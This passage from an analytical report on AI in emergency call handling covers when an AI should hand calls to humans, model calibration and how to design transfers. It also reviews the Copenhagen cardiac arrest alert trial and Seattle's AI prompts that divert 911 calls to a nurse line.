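A long queue can change whether the AI should hand over a call. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a caller to a non-emergency line has an emergency, and missing it counts as a loss of 1,000. If the AI treats the call as routine, the expected loss is 5. A call-taker would miss one in ten such emergencies, for an expected loss of 0.5, and the time they spend on the call counts as a further loss of 1. In the five-person centre from the earlier queue example, one extra call adds about 3 minutes to the total waiting time of all callers in a quiet hour and about 28 minutes in a busy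 one. If each of those minutes counts as a loss of 0.15, the total expected loss from handing over the call is about 1.95 in the quiet hour and 5.7 in the busy one, so handing over is better only in the quiet hour.

| Expected cost | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI treats the call as routine | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Handover: emergencies the call-taker misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Handover: the call-taker's time | 1.0 | 1.0 |
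| Handover: extra waiting for all callers | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| Handover: total | 1.95 | 5.7 |

The AI should hand the call to a human in the quiet hour but not in the busy one, because the probability that justifies a handover rises from about 0.16% to 0.58%.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) developed a rule of this kind for social media posts. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts a human should review, and these work badly because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Their algorithm estimates the delay a review would cause from the number of similar posts already waiting, and sends a post for review only if the expected loss avoided is greater than that delay.

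The paper compares each policy's average loss with that of an ideal policy. If the AI alone or humans alone make every decision, the gap grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays online. Under the paper's algorithm, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so when the time is a hundred times longer, the bound is only ten times larger.

A call centre shouldn't copy the rule directly, because during a busy hour a caller with a one-in-200 chance of an emergency would never reach a person. The AI can also ask the caller a question that makes the probability much clearer, which isn't possible with a post. If the doubt remains, the caller can wait behind more urgent callers, so that the handover delays few other people. The queue should then affect how soon these callers reach a person, but not whether they do.

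Lykouris and Weng also point out that humans correct the AI only on the posts it sends them. An AI that wrongly closes calls about, say, confused elderly relatives would likewise never learn of its mistakes. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends some posts for review mainly to learn from them, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. A centre could have staff review some calls that the AI would otherwise close.

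### Why overconfident models break both rules

Both rules depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose the model in the example puts the chance of an emergency at 0.05% instead of the true 0.5%. It would estimate a loss of 0.5 from keeping the call and 1.5 from a quiet-hour handover, so it would keep the call. The true losses are 5 and 1.95, so it should hand the call over. Chow's rule would also wrongly keep the call, because 0.05% is below the 0.1% at which handovers start.

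The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. But checking this takes a lot of data when the threshold is near 0.1%, because a centre would need about 10,000 calls scored at 0.1% to expect ten emergencies among them.

Lowering the threshold helps if the model is equally overconfident about everything. If it is well calibrated for chest pain and badly overconfident for seizures, no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which used satellite and aerial images, found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A centre could set one for each type of complaint, but it would have too few calls about rare complaints to set those thresholds well. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI, cites evidence that abstention can do harm for under-represented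 conditions even when a model's overall calibration looks good.

Language models often fail to detect that they lack the information to answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", some models still confidently chose a wrong answer. Only GPT-5's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, which was 82% to 84%, and it was slightly underconfident. The other four models were older or much smaller, so current models may do better. But *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain, so a centre can't assume that a more accurate model will hand over when it should.

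Most handovers should therefore depend on conditions that software can check without using the model's confidence estimate, such as whether the caller has given an address.

### Auto311, an early design

An early system used both kinds of trigger. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Auto311*, describe a prototype that they developed with Nashville's emergency communications department for non-emergency calls. It fills in a report as the caller speaks, and chooses its next question from whatever is still blank. It hands the call to a human in three situations:

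1. It is still uncertain about a piece of information after three turns of asking for clarification.
2. The caller repeatedly asks for a human.
3. The caller's words match a list of terms and patterns that suggest urgency.

Auto311 measures confidence by processing the same words several times with random parts of its neural network switched off, then checking how well the outputs agree. This avoids asking a model to rate itself, but the outputs can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the speech recogniser turns "Font" into "Bont", every run starts from the same mistake.

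Of the 11,796 recorded calls studied for Auto311, 38% involved more than one type of incident. One caller reported a damaged car and a missing wallet in the same sentence. Another reported an illegally parked car, then noticed its rust and missing bumper and decided it was abandoned. Auto311 therefore keeps re-estimating the incident type throughout the call. In simulated calls where the story changed, it adapted within three more turns. That delay is acceptable for an abandoned car, but it is slow if the caller adds that someone is inside.

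In 72% of cases, callers also gave more information than the call-taker had asked for. An AI that listens only for the answer to its last question could miss a detail that should trigger a handover.

Auto311 identified incident types well, with an average F1 score of 92.5%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 90% on welfare checks. The evaluation did not measure how often the handover rules caught real emergencies, which is what a centre most needs to know. The tests also used recordings and stitched-together conversations, so no caller spoke to the system.

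The second rule requires callers to ask for a person repeatedly, which is a mistake for an emergency service. Someone who asks once may have a good reason they can't explain to a machine, and may hang up rather than ask again.

### What has followed

Some of the same researchers have since worked on a system for training human call-takers. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, report that 190 people in Nashville used it for 1,120 sessions over six months. Preparing one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, so the system may ease the staff shortage without exposing callers to the AI's mistakes.

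Commercial systems now answer live non-emergency lines. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI answers every call to the police non-emergency number and sends potentially life-threatening ones to a 911 dispatcher (Police1, *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*). San Diego County's sheriff introduced a system in March 2026 that sorts calls before transferring them to a dispatcher or another agency (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*).

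The director of Salt Lake County's centre told KSL that its AI is "set very sensitive" and will pass any kind of emergency to a live dispatcher. The centre gets about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and officials say about 70% involve routine questions. The remaining calls average roughly 490 a day, and many will presumably need a person even if the AI never raises a false alarm.

These accounts describe the triggers only in general terms. A buyer should ask for the full list and what share of known emergencies it caught in a test.

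### What should trigger a handover

The list below would suit an AI on a non-emergency line. It allows another question only where the answer could settle the doubt quickly.

| Trigger | Why a person should take the call | Another question first? |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of immediate danger, including self-harm, a weapon or fear of someone | Delay does the most harm in these calls | No |
| The caller asks for a person | The caller may know something the AI hasn't asked about | No |
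| Silence, whispering or key presses instead of speech | The caller may be hiding or unable to speak | No |
| The caller seems to be a child | A child may agree with anything or freeze | No |
| Someone may need help and the location is unknown | A crew can't set off without it | Yes, while the call-taker is joining |
| The caller's words contradict each other, or contradict the sounds on the line | One of them is wrong, and the AI may believe the wrong one | One, about what the caller can see |
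| The story becomes more serious, or the caller takes back something serious | The caller may have found something worse, or someone may be listening | No |
| The AI can't follow the caller's speech or language | Any answer it records may be wrong | No |
| A question that could change the urgency has no clear answer | The AI would have to guess | One |
| No protocol fits, or the model rates the call as more urgent than the protocol does | The protocol may not cover the problem | No |
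| The same number calls again soon afterwards | The AI may have misjudged the first call, or the patient may be worse | No |
| The speech recogniser or another component stops working | The AI may be missing part of what the caller says | No |

A changing story can be a reason to hand the call to a person, but it needs a narrow definition. If every call with more than one type of incident went to a person, Nashville's call-takers would have had to take 38% of calls. A caller who moves from an illegally parked car to an abandoned one can stay with the AI, but a caller who reports shouting next door and then says "actually, it's nothing, forget it" should speak to a person.

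Calls with language problems need a person because automatic translation may go unchecked by any human. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre in an American city of 900,000 people, where software translates text messages to 911 and no human translator checks the results at the time or afterwards. Handing the call to someone who doesn't speak the caller's language solves little by itself, so the AI should request an interpreter at the same time.

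Each new trigger also adds false alarms. If ten triggers each fired independently on 2% of routine calls, about 18% of routine calls would go to a person. At Salt Lake County's volume, that would be about 210 calls a day. A centre that finds this too many should find the trigger that causes most of the false alarms and make it more precise. Raising every threshold instead would also remove triggers that rarely fire but catch serious cases.

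### Why the AI shouldn't cancel a handover

Once a trigger has fired, the AI should keep collecting information but shouldn't be able to cancel the handover. Otherwise it has to recognize every emergency twice, and it could wrongly dismiss one it had already caught.

In the earlier example of a line with 10,000 calls, an AI with 95% sensitivity and specificity catches 190 emergencies and raises 490 false alarms. Suppose asking a few more questions let it cancel 80% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the correct ones. It would avoid 392 needless handovers and miss 19 more emergencies, or about 21 handovers avoided for each extra miss. The questions are therefore worthwhile only if a miss is less than 21 times as bad as a needless handover, and few people would put the ratio that low.

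The evidence for cancelling a handoff is likely to be poor. A caller who suddenly insists that everything is fine may be embarrassed or under threat, and all four voice systems in the crying-caller test accepted that reassurance. The AI may also have prompted the reassurance with a leading question such as "So you're all right now?"

Auto311's handovers are already final, because it leaves the conversation once its rules detect urgency. A less drastic design would keep the AI on the line to pass any reassuring detail to the call-taker, who could then close the call in seconds. If the caller hangs up first, the case should stay open until a person has called back.

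### Making the transfer

In a cold transfer, also known as a blind transfer, the first party sends the call on and leaves. In a warm transfer, the first party stays to introduce the caller and pass on what they know. NENA's (2025) standard for calls between 911 and the 988 suicide and crisis line strongly recommends against cold transfers. The academy behind MPDS recommends a "hot transfer" with confirmation of the address, according to IAED Journal's *Ask Doc*.

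These rules are for humans, but the reasons for them apply at least as strongly to an AI. A caller who has just described an emergency to a machine and then hears a ringing tone may well think the call has failed. A good handover could go as follows:

1. The AI tells the caller that a person is joining and asks them to stay on the line. If someone may be listening, it says only "Please hold on."
2. It puts the location on the call-taker's screen first, then the callback number, then the reason for the handover.
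3. It adds the call-taker to the existing call. NENA (2024) calls this a conference transfer, and it means the caller is never alone on the line.
4. It gives a summary of about 20 words, which takes roughly eight seconds, starting with the location. The caller can hear it and correct it. If it isn't safe to speak, the summary appears only on the screen.
5. It stops talking to the caller once the call-taker takes over, and leaves when the call-taker has everything they need.

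The location comes first because it may not arrive automatically and is useful even if the line then drops. NENA notes that crisis counsellors can tell callers with a different emergency, such as a heart attack, to hang up and dial 911 if it is safe, because a direct call quickly gives the 911 centre their location. The greeting on Arlington County's non-emergency line also tells callers with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, according to Kane.

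That instruction is reasonable in a greeting, but riskier once a caller has started describing an emergency to the AI. NENA advises both services not to disconnect when it is unclear whether the caller will seek help elsewhere. The AI should keep the caller on the line and ask for the address.

The AI should give a specific reason for the handover. NENA asks crisis centres to tell 911 why they judged someone to be at imminent risk, such as a plan or steps already taken, and whether the information came from the person or from someone else. "Won't wake up, according to her neighbour" is much more useful than "high risk". *Tri-Cities Put AI on Their Fire Dispatch*, a Frontline Intelligence newsletter, reports that Aurelian's system gives the dispatcher the address, callback number, type of complaint, transcript and the caller's emotional state. The emotional state should come with a warning,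 because software detects emotion poorly in real emergency calls.

### What the call-taker should ask again

The call-taker should confirm the location and check for themselves whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, because an AI's mistake on any of these could be fatal. They should also ask again about whatever caused the handover, preferably in different words. Names, dates of birth and background can wait.

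Asking the caller everything again after a handover would take too long. The Scottish call-takers in the earlier study needed a median of 36 seconds to get the location and contact details. If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 10% for each minute without CPR, repeating that step would reduce it by about 6%. The human can instead check the address in a few seconds by saying, "You're at 14 Mill Lane. What's the nearest cross street?"

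The call-taker must also understand that "the AI is unsure" doesn't mean the call is minor. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who worked alone, clinicians who saw an AI's inaccurate predictions, and clinicians who were told the AI had withheld those predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives). *OmniMed-Jev*, summarizing related research, reports that clinicians who know a model has abstained miss more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model.

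These were not emergency calls, but the same could easily happen on the phone. A safer message would be "Breathing not established: ask now", because the call-taker would then know what to do about the uncertainty.

### Where the call joins the queue

A transfer doesn't help much if the caller joins the wrong queue. In Arlington, callers who opt out of the automated process join the non-emergency queue. That is fine for someone with a parking question, but call-takers answer 911 calls first, so a caller with chest pain who opted out would wait behind every 911 call.

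If the AI hands over a call because someone may be in danger, the call should join the 911 queue in order of urgency. Callers who only want to speak to a person should join the non-emergency queue as if they had been waiting there since their call began, so that trying the AI first doesn't lengthen their wait.

Centres also need to measure the wait for a human separately. The NENA standard that Morgan 911 reproduces defines answering time as the time from the call's arrival until two-way communication can begin. If an AI's greeting counts as an answer, a centre could meet the 15-second target on every call while callers with emergencies wait minutes for a human. The centre should start a second clock when the handover is triggered and stop it when a human speaks to the caller. The same target of 90% within 15 seconds seems a sensible starting point, because these callers need help as urgently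 as those who dialled 911.

### Dropped calls and outages

NENA tells centres to have a procedure for calls that drop during a transfer, and one of its training scenarios, "Who calls back?", shows why. A caller tells a crisis counsellor that they have taken 3,000 mg of an antidepressant. The caller's breathing and alertness get worse, and they hang up without giving a location.

The AI should hand the call to a named call-taker. As soon as the handover is triggered, the caller's number and everything the AI has learned should appear on that person's screen, so that nothing is lost if the line drops. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* suggests automated callback systems for centres with many calls. Software can redial, but a person should be on the line when the caller picks up. If nobody picks up and the location is known, the call-taker can send someone to check.

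The phone system should send a call to a human if the AI doesn't pick up within a few seconds or stops responding during the call. This rule has to run on separate equipment, because an AI that has crashed can't transfer the call itself.

The centre also needs enough staff to take over the AI's calls if it fails. If Salt Lake County's AI handled every non-emergency call and then failed, call-takers would suddenly get about 68 more calls an hour on average, and more in the daytime. A centre that had cut staff because the AI worked well would struggle to answer them. A simple recorded menu could reduce the load by answering routine questions and sending every other caller to a person.

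### When no human is free

The hardest case is a real emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, when every call-taker is busy and the AI has nobody to hand the call to.

The AI should first try to find a person anyway. It can alert every call-taker, and someone dealing with a noise complaint can put that caller on hold. A supervisor can take the call, or the phone system can send it to another centre. The 988 line already sends calls that local centres can't answer to national backup centres. In the earlier example, the wait averaged only about 40 seconds with likely emergencies at the front of the queue.

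During a storm or an attack, the wait for a call-taker could still be several minutes. The AI should then give first-aid instructions for a few conditions where delay is deadly, while it keeps trying to reach a person. There seems to be no good evidence yet on how well an AI coaches real callers through CPR, but even poor coaching could help. If a call-taker picks up after two minutes and nobody has started compressions by then, the chance of survival drops by about 19%. If the AI gets half of the callers to start immediately, the average drop is about 10%.

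This assumes that the instructions do no harm and don't slow down the call-taker who takes over. The AI should therefore read out instructions only from a script that the centre's medical director has approved. Good candidates are scripts for CPR, choking and putting pressure on a heavily bleeding wound. The AI should tell the call-taker which step the caller has reached, so that compressions don't stop while the call-taker restarts the script.

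The MPDS academy doesn't recommend that centres routinely transfer callers elsewhere for CPR instructions, partly because a centre without trained staff puts all its callers at risk. By the same reasoning, a centre that buys an AI to cover its busiest hours should choose one that can do more than ask callers to hold.

It is less clear whether the AI should also send help. Suppose sending an ambulance with sirens needlessly does 50 units of harm, each minute of delay in a real emergency does 100, and a call-taker will be free in *w* minutes. If *p* is the probability of a real emergency, sending help immediately is better when *p* × 100*w* > (1 − *p*) × 50. That requires *p* to be above 20% if the wait is two minutes, and above 67% if it is 15 seconds.

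The calculation assumes that a call-taker would have prevented every needless response. This overstates what call-takers can do, because most urgent responses already go to patients who turn out not to need them. The calculation also assumes that the AI's probability estimate is right and that an ambulance is available, which may not be true during a disaster.

Where dispatchers and call-takers are separate staff, a dispatcher may be free when all the call-takers are busy. The AI can then put the case on the dispatcher's screen and let them decide. This takes seconds, so the AI should always try it before dispatching automatically.

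If no dispatcher responds either, it seems reasonable to let the AI send one ambulance under strict conditions. The address must match the phone's location, and the caller's answers must place the call at the protocol's highest level, as when the patient isn't awake or breathing normally. The AI must also have spent a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, trying to reach a person. A human should review the decision as soon as one is free, and can recall the crew.

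The AI shouldn't send police on its own, because armed officers who arrive expecting violence can hurt someone, while an unneeded ambulance mostly wastes time. Language models are also least consistent on ambiguous reports of suspicious people. If a caller reports an attack and no call-taker is free, the AI should alert the dispatcher and a police supervisor directly and keep the line open.

The AI must never tell a caller that help is on the way before a crew has been assigned. A caller who wrongly believes help is coming may stop looking for a neighbour with a car, or stay in a building they should leave.

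## Advising a human call-taker who makes the decision

Often a call-taker is already talking to the caller, so the AI has no call to hand over. It can instead analyse the conversation and show advice on the call-taker's screen. This seems like the safest way to use AI on an emergency line, because a trained person hears every word and decides what to do. But the advice only helps if call-takers follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In the best trial so far, call-takers mostly acted as they would have without it.

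### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021) describes a randomised trial on live emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. All the call-takers, who were nurses and paramedics, took part.

The software transcribed each call and estimated from the text whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, updating the estimate every second. When the estimate crossed a set threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call-taker's main screen, while in the other, the system recorded the alert but didn't show it. Call-takers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

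The model processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about confirmed arrests. Its sensitivity was higher than the call-takers' (85.0% compared with 77.5%), but its specificity was lower (97.4% compared with 99.6%). In an earlier study of recorded calls, which included 108,607 calls according to Puticiu and colleagues, the model had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%. Getting almost the same results on live calls was an achievement, because many models do worse on live data than on old recordings.

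Showing the alerts to call-takers made little difference, however.

| Confirmed arrests that the model flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Mean time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Call-taker began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The researchers report a P value of .15 for the difference in recognition, so it could easily be due to chance.

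### Why the result says less than it seems to

The trial compared only calls that the model had flagged. Call-takers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls, but only 77.5% of all arrests, probably because the same words help both software and call-takers recognise an arrest. Alerts could have helped with only 32 of the 336 arrests in the group without them.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and the call-takers in their earlier study. But even if call-takers had recognised every arrest after seeing an alert, the difference would have been only 9.5 points.

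The published counts are consistent with alerts doing anything from lowering recognition by about 2 percentage points to raising it by about 7. If the true effect is the 2.6 points observed, alerts prevent about a quarter of the misses in flagged calls, which would be well worth having. A trial would need about 1,700 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Enrolling that many at Copenhagen's rate would take about seven years, so several cities would have to run the trial together.

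The same call-takers also handled calls in both groups. If they learned from the alerts to ask about breathing sooner, they would have done so on calls without alerts too, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

The small effect on timing is harder to dismiss, because there was room to improve. The model's alerts came about 20 seconds before call-takers recognised the arrest. If call-takers had acted on the alerts immediately, nearly all of that delay would have disappeared, but it shrank by only two seconds. In 22 calls, the call-taker never recognised the cardiac arrest despite the alert on the screen.

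The model is more than eight years old. A current one would presumably recognise more arrests, but that would not help much if call-takers ignored it too.

### What it would cost to obey every alert

The two groups together had 4,283 false alerts. In about two-thirds of them, the patient got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, which suggests that the model mostly flagged people who seemed very ill. The other 1,519 got a lesser response. If call-takers had acted on every alert, they would have sent 1,519 more full responses and recognised 54 more arrests, or about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised.

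The true number of extra responses for each additional arrest recognised may be somewhat lower. The 54 arrests come only from the 654 calls in the final analysis, while the 1,519 responses come from all the false alerts. Across all 1,110 arrests, the difference between 85.0% and 77.5% is about 83 arrests, which would mean about 18 extra responses for each. But some of those arrests were in repeat calls about the same patient, so recognising them again would have achieved nothing.

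Twenty-eight responses per arrest still seems worthwhile. On the survival estimates used earlier (49% with immediate resuscitation and 22% after a four-minute delay), that is about 100 extra responses for each life saved. Responding with sirens to every lower-priority caller in Denmark would have taken more than 5,000 for each death it might have prevented. The figure of 100 is optimistic, because the patients in the trial were 70 years old on average and only about a fifth had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. But even if the true number is several times higher, obeying the alerts would take far fewer responses to save a life.

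The extra responses would have come to about three a day, a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. The main objection is that each one also takes a physician-staffed vehicle, which is scarcer than an ambulance. A centre could avoid most of these extra physician trips by sending only the ambulance on an alert and adding the physician when the call-taker confirms the arrest.

### What researchers have tested since

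The evidence has grown slowly. A 2026 systematic review by Puticiu and colleagues included only three studies of cardiac arrest recognition and emergency response. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues describe their evaluation of AI advice on stroke as exploratory (*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, 2026). Lee, Kim and Chang reviewed research from around the world and concluded that these systems need testing in real use before they become routine (*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, 2026).

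The Swedish trial of AI ranking, described earlier, is the most encouraging later result, although it was borderline. Staff already had to choose between several waiting patients, so the advice applied to a decision they were already making. By contrast, a cardiac arrest alert interrupts a call-taker who may be pursuing another explanation.

AI advice has often worked in other parts of medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) found that AI-assisted care did better than usual care in 30 of 39 trials. The 39 included the Copenhagen trial. Fifteen tested AI during endoscopy, where a doctor sees the inside of the gut through a camera and can check a suspected growth by looking at it. A call-taker can check a suspected cardiac arrest only by asking the caller another question.

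*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen tool alerted call-takers without explaining how it reached its predictions. An alert that said "Caller described snoring. Ask if the chest is rising." would give the call-taker something to do in the next five seconds. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems that suggest follow-up questions like this, but says they are still investigational.

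### Seattle's prompts to send less help

In Seattle, AI advises call-takers to send less help, whereas in Copenhagen it advised them to send more. Software from the Danish company Corti has analysed every medical 911 call to Seattle's fire department since December 2023. When it detects a call that seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it shows the call-taker a prompt suggesting a transfer. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the arrangement and put its cost at about $260,000 a year.

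The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls for missed questions. Staff could review only a small share of those calls, so this was a sensible and fairly safe way to start.

The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. In 2022, the city exempted ambulances ordered by its nurses from the usual time standards and stopped tracking them. *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* (Steen, 2026) reports that late ambulances led to $1.4 million in penalties under AMR's contract that year. So the AI's advice moves patients into a queue where AMR pays no penalty for late ambulances.

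Few results have been published. The department says transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, correcting the 50% figure in a Corti press release. If transfers would otherwise have stayed level, about a quarter of the callers who now go to the nurse line would previously have stayed with the fire department. Some of them may be better off with a nurse, and the change may have freed ambulances for sicker patients. But the department told Beekman that it had no metrics on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

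The prompts also failed to achieve one of their main aims. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that call-takers would start using the nurse line at more similar rates, but he said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. If everyone gets prompts by the same rules, some call-takers are probably following them much more readily than others. Sayre nevertheless said the system had been shown to work and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls next, which seems premature without outcome data.

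A wrong transfer to the nurse line could dangerously delay care. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after being transferred there, even though she called 911 back several times. She later died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that AMR settled in 2026. This happened before the live prompts started, but callers whom the AI now helps to divert go to the same nurse line, and the same exemption from time standards still applies.

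### The 2019 warning and the council's questions

A technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department about AI bias in 2019, before any live prompts existed. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that she recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but that little was apparently done about her recommendations. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts now want the city to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

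Nobody has shown that Seattle's prompts are biased, but speech recognisers make more errors with some accents and with speech affected by illness, so the software could miss a symptom that would have kept the caller out of the nurse line. Even if the call-taker heard the symptom correctly, a conflicting prompt could make them doubt what they heard.

The city council's public safety committee questioned the department in September 2026. Fire chief Harold Scoggins stressed that the call-taker still decides. He also said that the prompts draw on the caller's pace and tone as well as their words, according to Beekman's report on the hearing, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Using pace and tone is worrying in a system that suggests less urgent care, because a calm voice is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

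The department couldn't tell the council what happens to callers after a transfer. Steen reports that it had diverted an estimated 9,000 calls. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged the city wasn't tracking the calls and described the system as a response to a rapidly rising call load. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, so it would have to agree to any change before that contract ends.

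Corti replies that trained call-takers make every decision under the department's own protocols, and that its software supports their judgement without overriding it. The department calls its approach conservative and doesn't penalise call-takers who ignore prompts. Neither reply addresses whether those decisions are good. The University of Washington is now evaluating the programme, and should report what happened to patients after prompted and unprompted transfers, not just how often call-takers agreed with the AI.

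The Seattle Fire Department has handled a newer Corti product, an AI note-taking tool, more carefully. Under its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews testing the tool tell patients beforehand, and patients can refuse.

### Ignoring advice and relying on it too much

Call-takers can go wrong by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice. Call-takers in the Copenhagen trial mostly ignored the alerts, and a review cited in the trial's paper found that clinicians seldom use decision-support tools even when they consider them useful. The paper also cites a large trial of software that interprets a baby's heart rate during labour, which found no evidence that the software reduced poor outcomes.

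Call-takers had some reason to ignore the alerts. Only about 18% were for confirmed arrests, and call-takers recognised most of those anyway. In the study's final analysis, 32 of the 2,661 alerts in the hidden-alert group, or one in 83, involved an arrest that the call-taker missed. Experienced call-takers would therefore expect most alerts to be wrong or redundant, but patients whose arrests are missed still need CPR.

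The whole centre received only about five alerts a day, so their number doesn't seem to have been the problem. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts, but the system would also fail to catch some of the cardiac arrests that call-takers miss. It would probably be better to suppress the alert once the call-taker has started CPR instructions or sent a full response, since it then adds nothing.

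Over-reliance is harder to study on emergency calls, and nobody seems to have measured it well among call-takers. In the experiment on withheld predictions described earlier, inaccurate advice led clinicians to make worse decisions. They also missed more problems when the AI withheld its prediction, so they may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. A call-taker could do the same when no alert appears.

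The Copenhagen trial couldn't test whether call-takers would start to trust a blank screen, as they might in routine use. Half of the alerts were hidden, and the software was down for about a quarter of calls without the call-takers knowing, so they had no reason to assume that no alert meant no emergency.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI flags 85 out of 100 arrests. Call-takers working alone recognise 78, of which the AI would flag 70 and miss 8. In the last row, they obey every alert but recognise only 4 of the arrests the AI misses, instead of 8.

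| How call-takers use the AI | Arrests recognised when it always runs | Arrests recognised when it is down for a quarter of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 78 | 78 |
| Obey alerts and listen as carefully as before | 93 | 89 |
| Obey alerts and relax when there are none | 89 | 77 |

If the AI is always running, even call-takers who rely on it too much do much better than those who ignore it. If it is down as much as it was in Copenhagen, they do slightly worse than if the centre had never had it. A centre should therefore make it clear to call-takers when the AI is off, and have them handle some calls without it to keep their skills.

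Call-takers may also accept some kinds of advice more readily than others. An arrest alert brings more work and the risk of an embarrassing false alarm, while a prompt to use the nurse line offers a quick way to finish a call when the queue is long. This may be why transfers rose in Seattle while recognition hardly changed in Copenhagen, though the nurse line was fairly new and its use might have grown anyway. If call-takers do favor advice that makes their work easier, they are most likely to over-rely on advice that lowers urgency, where over-reliance does the most harm.

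### When the AI and the call-taker disagree

A natural rule is that the AI may raise a call's urgency by itself but may lower it only if a human agrees, because a missed emergency is usually much worse than a needless response. In practice, the rule mainly determines what happens if the call-taker does nothing.

| Call-taker's code | AI's estimate | If the call-taker does nothing | If the call-taker responds |
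|---|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | More urgent | The call becomes more urgent | The call-taker can cancel the change by giving a reason |
| More urgent | Less urgent | The call-taker's code stands | The call-taker can accept the lower urgency |

In the Copenhagen trial, nothing happened when a call-taker ignored an alert. Under this rule, an ambulance would go unless the call-taker stopped it. Call-takers in the trial recognised arrests about 20 seconds after the alert on average, so waiting 30 seconds before acting would avoid many unnecessary interventions and mostly affect arrests that call-takers would otherwise miss or recognise late.

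A call-taker who cancels the AI's cardiac arrest alert should give a fact from the call as the reason. That the caller sounds calm is not enough, because it doesn't rule out an arrest. If the call-taker has just heard the man speak, he is not in cardiac arrest at that moment, so the call-taker's code should stand. The AI should be able to raise the alert again if the caller then says that the man has stopped answering.

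If call-takers can cancel the responses that alerts trigger, they will send far fewer needless ones but miss some cardiac arrests. Suppose Copenhagen's call-takers had cancelled 80% of the 1,519 needless responses and, by mistake, 20% of the 54 correct ones. They would have sent about 300 needless responses and recognised 43 extra arrests, or about 7 needless responses for each extra arrest. Compared with obeying every alert, they would have avoided about 110 needless responses for each arrest they missed. It isn't obvious that this is a good trade, so a centre should measure how often its call-takers cancel correctly before it decides how much freedom to give them.

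The rule adds more ambulance responses as the AI looks for more conditions. One arrest detector would have added 2.7% to Copenhagen's lights-and-sirens responses. Ten detectors that each added as many, for different patients, would add 27%. A general-purpose language model could add even more, since the unaided one in the nurse-line test over-triaged 44% of scenarios. An AI should therefore send an ambulance by itself only for a few conditions that kill within minutes, and only if tests on local calls show an acceptable number of needless responses per emergency found. For anything else, it can raise the urgency by prompting the call-taker to ask a question or asking a second call-taker to listen.

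The rule can also lose the benefit of an AI that is better than people at recognising minor cases. In the Singapore study, call-takers over-triaged 45.7% of cases and the model 31.1%. If the service always used the more urgent of the two judgements, over-triage could not fall below 45.7%, and it could reach almost 77% if the call-takers and the model over-triaged different patients. Under-triage could not exceed the call-takers' 6.7%, and would probably fall. A service with plenty of ambulances might accept that trade-off, but one that is already short of them could harm more patients than it helped. Such a service would need call-takers to accept some of the AI's suggestions to lower urgency.

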